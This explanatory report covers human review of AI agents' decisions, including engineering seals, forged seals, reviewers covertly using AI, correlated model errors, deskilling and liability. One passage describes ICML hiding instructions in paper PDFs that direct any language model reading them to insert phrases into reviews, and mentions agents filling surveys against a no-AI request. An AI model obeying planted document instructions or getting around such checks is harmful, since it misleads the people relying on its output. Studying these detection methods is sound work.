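Neither side has much evidence. NSPE, NCEES and the North Carolina board cite no measurements of how many more errors an engineer catches by joining early. Their position still seems right for most structural work, because a review good enough to replace responsible charge would require the engineer to visit the site, choose the loads again and do independent calculations. That is much of the design work, so the deployer would save little.

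Late review works better in addition to an engineer's direction of the design than in place of it. If the wall matters enough, the association can have one engineer direct the design and another, who didn't work on it, check the finished version. This gives the association an independent check, which a seal alone doesn't provide.

### Removing the wall

The association can use its agent on the project and still get a lawful seal if it brings the engineer in before the agent designs anything:

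1. **Engage the engineer.** The association confirms that the engineer has a licence in the state where the building stands and experience with this kind of work. The engineer visits the building, works out what the wall supports, and decides whether removing it is feasible.
2. **Agree the inputs and constraints.** The engineer sets the loads, the materials, the edition of the building code and the limits on the design, such as keeping the tenants' escape route clear. They also specify what the agent may do alone. It might draw details and compare prices but not choose the beam.
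3. **Review the work in stages.** The agent proposes two or three arrangements, and the engineer chooses one before the agent draws the connections. If the agent wants to change an input, it has to stop and ask.
4. **Check the result independently.** The engineer recalculates the important figures and compares the drawings with the building.
5. **Keep the calculations.** The file should contain the inputs, the agent's outputs, the engineer's own calculations, and the changes the engineer made or refused. These records are evidence that the engineer directed the work.
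6. **Seal the final version.** The association's software blocks the order to the builder until it has the sealed plans and any permit the work needs. If the builder opens the wall and finds something unexpected, the question goes to the engineer, not the agent.

The independent check should cover the building code as well as the arithmetic. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on how architects can verify AI-assisted work, describes a hypothetical set of plans that cites a provision on how long a building's frame must resist fire. The language model has combined the basic code with another jurisdiction's amendment, so the provision doesn't exist in the code that applies. The architect reads the conclusion but never the provision, and seals the plans. Looking up the citation in the right edition would take a few minutes, but nobody in the firm is assigned to do it.

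The same article recommends recording what the AI contributed, who tested it, how, against which source, and what they found. This is more useful than a note that the engineer "reviewed the AI output". However, *Reasonable Control* warns that following its method doesn't prove that an architect met their legal duties, and documenting a poor check wouldn't make the wall any safer.

### Lent and forged seals

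Some professionals let others use their seals. Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reports a case from the US Virgin Islands in which Francisco Nadal, an engineer, let Wayne Callwood put Nadal's seal on land surveys. Nadal had not prepared, supervised or reviewed the surveys, had never visited the properties, and had no surveyor's licence.

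In January 2026 the licensing board suspended both men's engineering licences for six months. They must complete an eight-hour ethics course before they can return, and will then be on probation for a year. Using another person's seal is also a misdemeanour there, punishable by a fine or imprisonment. The board took more than two and a half years to decide the complaint. The surveyor who filed it said the board had declined to rule on whether the surveys were accurate.

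Callwood testified that a student had made the seal on a computer, misspelling Nadal's name, and that the seal was part of the template for all his drawings. An agent with access to such a template could put a seal on every drawing it produced without anyone deciding to seal them. The association should keep images of seals out of the files its agent can use.

Other seals are forged. In April 2025, someone applied to Oklahoma's health department to build a public bathing place at an apartment complex. The application named the engineer Wara Mendieta, who had left the firm Ish & Associates in 2023. The seal appeared to be altered, the signature didn't match the one on file, and Mendieta told the licensing board that he had neither done nor authorised the work.

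The board found that the firm and Earnest Isch, whose own engineering licence was not current, had used a fraudulent seal knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. It also found that they had ignored its subpoenas. It proposed fining each of them $20,000, and the state attorney general's office approved the proposal in March 2026 (Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026)).

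The email address on the application belonged to the firm, not to Mendieta, so anyone who used it to confirm the seal would have reached the people who submitted the application. A deployer should contact the engineer using details from the licensing board and ask whether they sealed this particular document.

NCEES's law enforcement committee reports a rise in complaints about contractors on freelance websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer who use real engineers' names and seals without permission. Many of the contractors are abroad or in another state, and most boards have no power to take legal action against the websites. NCEES has set up a Fraudulent Seals Working Group, according to its *2026 POLC Minutes* (2026).

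An agent told to "get these plans sealed" for the lowest price might well end up on one of these sites. It would receive a drawing that looks right, from someone who may not be an engineer. The association should choose the engineer itself and prevent its agent from buying a seal from anyone else.

Public licence information that helps people verify a licence can also help forgers. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects removed individual engineers' and architects' licence numbers from its online search because people had used public licence information to create false seals, according to its *Individual License Numbers Removed from Licensee Lookup*. A deployer can still verify a number by phone or email. Removing the numbers makes forgery only a little harder, because a forger can also copy one from any sealed drawing.

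### Tying a seal to one version of a file

A picture of a seal gives an electronic file almost no security, because anyone who has the file can copy the picture into another. A digital signature is much harder to misuse. As with the signed approvals described earlier, the engineer signs with a private key, and the signature matches only the file they signed. If the agent later changes the beam from 10 inches deep to 8, the signature will no longer match when the builder's software checks it.

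NCEES's model rules set four requirements for a digital signature. It must be unique to the person using it, verifiable, under that person's sole control, and linked to the document so that any change to the data invalidates it. The 2026 proposal would replace this list with a shorter definition that doesn't mention sole control. That would be a pity, because an engineer who gives their key to an assistant or an AI agent lets them apply the engineer's seal, however good the cryptography is.

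The committee behind the proposal accepts that new definitions won't stop fraud. Its chair has suggested replacing the traditional stamp and its digital copies with full digital authentication, similar to what banks use. This would help prevent forgery, but only if the system also confirmed that the person holding the key had a current licence. It wouldn't show whether the engineer had responsible charge of the work.

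A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is the latest version. If the engineer seals one set of plans in May and a corrected set in June, the signature on the May set will still pass the check. The association should keep a list of current versions that its agent can't edit, and have the software compare the builder's order with that list. Printed copies need the same care, since a builder can't run the check on paper.

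Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which governs electronic identification and trust services, an "electronic seal" comes from an organisation rather than a licensed professional. Individuals make electronic signatures instead. The seal helps to show which organisation issued a document and that nobody has changed it since. If the seal is "qualified", which requires a certificate from an approved provider, the law presumes both unless someone proves otherwise.

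An organisation doesn't need a professional licence to get an eIDAS seal, and its software can apply the seal automatically to thousands of documents. An engineer who wants to take personal responsibility for a drawing would instead use an electronic signature, together with any professional mark that national law requires. If a European landlord put its own qualified seal on an agent's plans for removing a wall, the builder could be confident that the plans came from the landlord, but an engineer might never have checked them.

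## When the reviewer uses AI tools

A clerk checking the refusal of claim 2207 could paste the tenant's bank statements into a chatbot, ask whether the refusal is right, and approve the refusal when the chatbot agrees. The housing association has then paid for a person's judgement and received the chatbot's answer under that person's name. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the agent, it may well repeat the agent's mistake of counting the savings transfer as income, and the file will still show a human approval. Lawyers and engineers, who charge much more for a review, can do the same.

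### Four uses of a tool

Reviewers can use AI to look up sources, draft an explanation, get a second opinion, or make the whole decision. Looking up sources weakens the review least. A lawyer who asks a tool which notice period applies and then reads the statute is relying on the statute. The check loses its value if the lawyer never reads the statute, as with the invented citations, or if the tool leaves out a rule that matters.

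A clerk who has already decided a case might ask an AI tool to draft the reasons. The judgement is still the clerk's, but the explanation is no longer evidence that the clerk thought about the case. Length and detail don't reliably show whether the clerk wrote it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that suspected AI-written answers to a survey question had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest.

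A second opinion from an AI tool can help reviewers catch more errors if the tool flags ones they missed. But a reviewer who consults the tool before studying the case no longer gives an independent judgement, and automation bias makes the tool's answer hard to reject.

When a reviewer leaves the whole judgement to an AI tool, the check catches only what the tool catches. That may be quite good, since the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers refused. But the deployer could have bought the same answer for much less, doesn't know which model gave it, and will count it as a human check. It probably won't count as a human decision where the law requires one.

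### How often reviewers use AI

In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues looked at workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Using a classifier and keystroke records, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model to summarise a text.

Xu and Malkin collected newer data in July and August 2025 by paying 250 people on MTurk and on Prolific, a platform geared to academic research, to answer a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%). Everyone had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a high rating did not rule out this behavior.

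These figures rest on indirect evidence, such as pasted text, and someone might paste in an answer they wrote themselves in another program. The samples are also small, so the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Some of the MTurk respondents may have been clicking at random or running scripts. But the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, so a deployer should ask where a review service recruits its reviewers.

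In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers reported seeing some that a language model had produced. The most common clue was the writing style, but a clerk who only clicks "approve" leaves no writing to check.

The evidence on professionals comes mainly from academic peer review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, a machine learning conference, caught 506 reviewers in 2026 who had agreed not to use a language model but used one anyway. They wrote 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1% of all reviews, but the detection method catches only careless use. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, more than half of researchers said they had used AI in peer review, according to the website AI Productivity. That may include people who only polished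 their English. Lawyers and engineers may behave differently from either group.

A reviewer may no longer need to copy and paste, because some AI agents can fill in web forms themselves. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three AI agents that operate a web browser to fill in their survey. With the simplest instruction, Perplexity's agent completed the basic version in all 10 attempts, Claude in 5 and Gemini in none. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity still finished 7 of 30. Across all versions, the agents completed 63 surveys and answered in 61 of them that an AI had helped. Asking reviewers whether an AI helped is therefore worthwhile, although a user could tell an agent to lie.

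The usual screening doesn't solve this. Known-answer items check only whether answers are correct, so a clerk who hands everything to a good model will pass. Speed is also a poor guide. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 6 for the others, though that difference could be chance.

### Different models, same wrong answers

If two clerks let the same model decide a claim, the association pays twice for one opinion. Suppose each clerk misses 20% of errors, the model also misses 20%, and their mistakes are all independent. If 8% of clerks let the model decide, as a pessimistic reading of the Prolific figure suggests, a random pair misses 4.1% of errors, barely more than the 4% expected without AI. If 83.7% do, the pair misses about 15%.

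Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a more accurate model may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for another model to catch.

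The overlap also matters when a reviewer uses a tool to check the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against other models' answers and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct. A tool that does well on general questions could still fail on the cases the agent gets wrong, so the association should test it on the agent's past mistakes.

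A majority vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to identify which one from the vote.

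Pooling the findings of several AI systems works better when the task is to list possible errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model found 71.6% of the planted errors, and the pooled models found 83.3%.

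This is consistent with the Colombian result, because a pooled list keeps a lone correct objection that a majority vote would discard. The list also includes every model's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. A missing February bank statement is a similar error, so clerks should look for gaps in the file themselves.

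### When AI help improves a review

In some settings, AI makes reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant on a task much like checking the arrears claim. Reviewers decided whether a case met the requirements for a default judgment, such as evidence that the defendant had agreed to the debt. The assistant raised their average accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over 25%. Most of the improvement was in precision, meaning that reviewers were right more often when they found that a requirement was met. There was no evidence that they missed more of the requirements that were met.

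Each requirement was a specific question, and the assistant cited its sources, so a reviewer could check a suggestion without rereading the whole file. If a chatbot replies only "the refusal is correct", a clerk has no reasons or sources to check.

Colonoscopy tools also give the doctor something to inspect by marking possible growths on the live image. The evidence on which doctors benefit is contradictory. In the Danish trial reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they did not. The gain was statistically significant among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among the less experienced.

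In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in Norway, with the same product and the same cut-off for experience. The share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, while experienced doctors didn't improve. The studies counted different growths, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a deployer can't predict from experience alone which reviewers a tool will help.

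An AI tool helps reviewers most when it finds things they overlook, as long as they keep looking for the rest. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that AI reviewers of scientific papers concentrated on technical details, while human reviewers raised more of the broader concerns. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which AAAI, an AI conference, added AI reviews to its human ones. Of the survey respondents, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. A modest 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper, but a second opinion is useful even if it changes only the views that were wrong.

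### Unaided skill after routine AI use

Reviewers who regularly use a tool could become worse at checking without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI for some examinations in late 2021. In the three months before the change, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

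The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than AI may have caused it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues add that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

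*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues later called their work "hypothesis-generating".

The Norwegian trial tested doctors before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no significant loss of skill afterwards. Experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. But the trial couldn't rule out a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations. Both results could be right if people pay less attention while they are used to having help.

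A clerk who uses an AI tool for some claims and not others is in the same position as the Polish doctors. In a published letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) advise measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI turned off. The association can do both, and they take little enough effort to be worth doing even if the Polish result turns out to be wrong.

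### Rules for each tier

The table suggests which uses a deployer could allow. No tier should let a reviewer leave the whole judgement to an AI tool, because a deployer who would accept a model's answer can buy it directly, test it, and record it as an automatic check.

| Tier | Looking up sources | Drafting the explanation | Second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened check | Yes, with a tool the deployer supplies | No, the reviewer enters the key figures and a short reason | Yes, after the reviewer has recorded an answer |
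| Multi-person agreement | Yes, if each reviewer opens the documents | No | Only after everyone has voted |
| Registered professional sign-off | Yes, if the professional opens every source they rely on | Yes, after the professional has noted a conclusion | Yes, after the professional has noted a conclusion |
| Licensed seal | Yes, if the engineer opens every source they rely on | Yes, after the engineer has noted a conclusion | Yes, on a design the engineer has directed, using inputs the engineer has verified |

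When the association supplies the AI tool, tenants' bank statements stay out of the clerks' personal chatbot accounts. The association also knows which model its reviewers use and can choose one that differs from the agent's.

Reviewers should answer before consulting the tool, for the same reason that they should answer before seeing the agent's answer. The software can keep the tool closed until the clerk has entered an answer, then store both that answer and any later change. On items whose correct answer is already known, the association can use these records to check whether the tool leads to more corrections than new errors. For a 40-dollar refund, the association might reasonably show the tool's suggestions from the start to save time.

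The reviewer should also keep the tool's output, along with the question, the tool's name and version, and the date, because the same question may get a different answer next month. If the association later finds a mistake, these records can show whether the tool misled the clerk or the clerk ignored a correct warning.

Another useful test is to ask reviewers to explain an answer without AI, which resembles North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce AI output. A manager could pick one approval in fifty and phone the clerk that day to ask which deposits counted as income and why. The clerk may open the file but not use AI. A good answer shows that the clerk can judge the claim, though they may have worked it out only during the call. A clerk who can't explain the answer even with the file open probably never understood it.

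### Newfoundland and Labrador's guideline

The engineering regulator of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador has adopted similar rules. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which its board approved in May, covers engineers and geoscientists. Members who don't follow it could face discipline. They must:

- test a tool on problems with known answers and look for the conditions in which it fails;
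- verify its output independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment";
- record the tool, its version, its role in the work and the steps they took to validate the output;
- tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences the work.

PEGNL accepts that engineers can't inspect the inner workings of most language models, and asks for more human review to compensate. It permits an engineer to optimise a manual structural design with AI and then verify the result by hand. It objects to using unverified AI drawings as final deliverables and to relying solely on AI for earthquake analysis.

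The duty to test the tool is a good addition to the rules for each tier, since most deployers would think only of testing the reviewer. The duty to disclose goes further than Case 24-2, which left disclosure to the contract. But PEGNL is inconsistent about when disclosure is required. One passage requires transparency about AI's role in any professional work product, while others require disclosure only when the effect is material, so under those an engineer who decides that the effect was minor need not tell the client.

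The guideline also doesn't require engineers to form a view before consulting the tool, or to keep its full output. "Professional judgment" is a loose standard for verification, because an engineer could claim to have exercised it after reading a plausible answer. A deployer who wants the calculations redone should put that in the contract.

### A ban or a duty to disclose

The ICML conference banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews. It did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

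The organisers hid an instruction in every paper's PDF for any language model that read it to include two phrases in the review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so a person was very unlikely to use both by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who broke the ban.

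A reviewer can defeat hidden prompts by removing them or rewriting the model's answer, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the critic Atito calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, considers them feasible. They suit a deployer less well than a conference, because hidden instructions in a tenant's file could also confuse the deployer's own agent.

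Gentler measures have uncertain effects. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, the number flagged for AI use fell from 4 in 50 to none, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were then low-quality, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data.

With a disclosure rule, a conference doesn't have to catch every use of AI, but the rule depends on reviewers' honesty. ICLR, another machine learning conference, lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. In a survey, Xu and Malkin asked people whether they had used AI and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 people on Prolific denied using it, including the 5 whom the researchers had flagged. On MTurk, 19 of the 41 flagged people admitted it.

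Disclosure is still the better default, because an unenforceable ban puts honest reviewers at a disadvantage against those who ignore it. The deployer should ask which tool the reviewer used, for which of the four purposes, and whether it changed the answer, because "AI was used" is too vague to act on. The deployer must not reduce reviewers' work or pay for disclosing a permitted use, or they will stop disclosing. A lawyer or an engineer also risks more than a clerk by lying about AI use, since a false statement to a client can lead to professional discipline.

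A ban on AI tools makes sense for votes that are supposed to be independent and for tests of unaided skill. The association can enforce it reasonably well if the clerks work in its office, on computers that block other programs, like those some schools use for exams. It can do little to enforce a ban on a stranger working from home, who can photograph the screen with a phone.

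## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

If an AI agent's decision harms a tenant, the housing association will usually have to put it right, even if a clerk, a lawyer or an engineer approved the decision. The approval may give the association someone to share the cost with, and a professional body may punish a member who checked carelessly, but the association will probably still bear some of the loss.

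At least five parties could have contributed to the error:

- the model developer, which built the AI model inside the agent (another company may have turned the model into a product for landlords);
- the deployer, here the association, which chose the agent and set its rules;
- the review service, which recruited and screened the reviewers;
- the reviewer, who approved the decision;
- the reviewer's employer or firm, which set the workload and generally answers in law for its employees' negligence.

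The agent is not on the list because nobody can sue it. In a paper described in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps" where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. The commission raises the "potentially radical option" of giving AI systems legal personality, but thinks current systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. Legal personality would help a tenant only if the agent had money or insurance. Otherwise, a company could leave its riskiest decisions to an agent that couldn't pay damages.

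### Four kinds of responsibility

After a wrong decision, someone may have to compensate the victim, face professional discipline, repay another party under a contract, or accept moral blame, though one person rarely faces all four.

Suppose two clerks from a review service approve the wrongful refusal of hardship claim 2207, which costs the tenant 2,000 dollars. The association owes the tenant that money and may recover some of it from the service if their contract allows. No professional body can discipline the clerks, because they need no licence. If a manager withheld the bank statements from them, the manager deserves most of the blame but may never pay anything.

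### What a deployer answers for

The best-known ruling on a deployer's liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's bereavement policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim.

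Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

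The ruling has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a better-prepared company might have done better. Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care, so a deployer with a well-run human check could argue that it took such care.

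Still, other courts are very likely to agree that a company can't pass responsibility to its own software. For many errors, it won't matter how careful the deployer was. For example, if a tenant has overpaid by 40 dollars, the association owes the money no matter how carefully a clerk checked the refund.

California has put part of this principle into law. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section creates no new right to compensation, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A Californian landlord could therefore still argue that the lawyer who approved a bad court claim was at fault, but not that its AI agent autonomously caused the harm. The law firm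 Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is closer to the text than the bill's author's description, "a simple but powerful guardrail", quoted in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

### Defective software in the EU

The company that made the agent may also be liable, particularly in Europe. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

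It covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial loss, discrimination, and damage to property used only for work. A tenant hurt by a collapsing ceiling could claim under it, but one who missed a refund could not. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives a chatbot's bad career tip as another example of something the rules would not cover.

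A landlord can also count as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A landlord that builds its own agent may therefore face product liability itself.

The directive also limits how much a human check can protect the manufacturer. The manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a faulty agent chose too small a beam and an engineer failed to notice, the manufacturer would still owe the tenant full compensation, though it might then recover some of the money from the engineer under national law.

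Review records could determine the outcome of such a case. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court must presume the product was defective, although the defendant can rebut that presumption. Germany's version also lets courts order disclosure from outsiders such as suppliers and service providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Such an order could well cover a review service's logs. Injured people generally have up to ten years from the product's release to start a claim, so a deployer should keep records of safety-related reviews at least that long.

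Each EU country has to put the directive into national law, and until it does, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Many countries were late. With under four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

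People in the EU mostly depend on national contract, housing and negligence law to recover financial losses, such as those from a refused hardship claim. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed some of the difficulties of proving fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). EU lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

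The new directive applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The Law Commission's *Product liability* (2026) consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes similar rules for software in Great Britain. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), if a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, one proposal would require the defendant either to accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or to try to disprove it.

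### The standard of care for professionals

Negligence law generally judges professionals by what a reasonably competent member of their profession would have done, whatever tool they used. The tool can affect what counts as reasonable, but the professional still owes the duty of care.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, has applied this approach to AI in a statement on English law. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement On Liability* explains that the draft started from the premise that AI can't be legally responsible, so liability must fall on people or companies. The final version says contracts will probably settle most disputes and negligence will cover much of the rest, according to Mondaq's *AI Liability*. It also concludes that professionals may sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. For example,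 if competent lawyers routinely used a tool that detected invented citations in a minute, a lawyer who refused to use it could struggle to defend a brief full of them. The statement isn't binding, but it is a reasonable guide to how English judges might think.

A professional doesn't owe care to everyone a mistake affects. The association's lawyer owes it to the association, generally not to the tenant on the other side of the case. But US federal law lets people sue lawyers who regularly collect consumer debts for demanding money that isn't owed, unless the demand was a genuine mistake made despite reasonable precautions. Some courts have applied this law to unpaid rent. An engineer owes care to the people a falling ceiling could hurt, so the injured tenant can probably claim against the engineer directly.

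Courts can also sanction the lawyer, and a licensing board can suspend the engineer, but those penalties don't usually compensate the tenant.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for harm involving an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system, instead of on someone who could have prevented the harm. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

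One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on those mistakes hid how automation had left pilots with less practice for such an emergency.

A clerk can end up in a similar position. Suppose the association gives one clerk 200 hardship refusals to check in an eight-hour day, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds each. If adding up the deposits takes ten minutes per refusal, checking them all properly would take more than 33 hours. By setting that quota, the manager would have decided that most refusals would go unchecked, even though the clerk's name would be on every approval.

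One could reply that removing named people makes accountability worse. If no particular person has to approve a refusal, everyone can blame the system and has little reason to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, similarly require at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand what it can do and their responsibility for its effects.

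This is a good reason to name someone, if the person can really refuse. Elish objects to responsibility without control, so the two positions are compatible. But a deployer can name a reviewer for almost nothing, without spending the much larger amount needed to give that reviewer enough time and evidence.

A fair allocation of responsibility would therefore depend on whether the reviewer had four things:

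- **Information:** the evidence that would have revealed the error.
- **Time:** long enough to examine it.
- **Competence:** the skill to recognise the error.
- **Authority:** the power to stop the decision without losing pay or work for doing so.

If one was missing, responsibility should move to whoever failed to supply it. For the overloaded clerk, that is the manager. A lawyer who receives no proof of notice has less excuse, because they can ask for it or decline to sign. Professionals are supposed to recognise when they lack the information or skill for a job, and that is part of what the deployer pays for.

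Even a reviewer with all four will miss some errors. The association accepted those misses when it chose the check, so it should bear their cost. It would be fair to penalise the clerk for approving refunds unread, or for falling well below the expected catch rate, but not for each miss.

This is a test of fairness, not a rule of law, though courts ask some of the same questions when deciding whether someone took reasonable care.

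### How people assign blame

Using AI can make a professional look more culpable for the same conduct. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

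| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found the problem, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

When the radiologist missed something that the AI had found, the share who sided with the patient rose by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. The radiologist had little or no protection if the AI had missed it too. Similarly, an agent's mistake is unlikely to excuse a clerk who approves its wrong refusal.

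These results also imply that reviewers have a selfish reason to defer to AI. A lawyer who overrides a tool's warning and turns out to be wrong may look worse than one who had no warning, so lawyers might accept false alarms to be safe. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed this penalty for the brain bleed but reduced it much less for the cancer. The association should still keep its tools' false alarm figures, because overriding a warning that is wrong half the time is weak evidence of carelessness.

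People don't punish every use of AI, however. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice didn't similarly help the doctor.

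Some experimental evidence also supports Elish's concern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described to participants fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less. A wrong decision that passes human review usually involves mistakes by both the agent and the reviewer, so people may blame the agent's maker too little.

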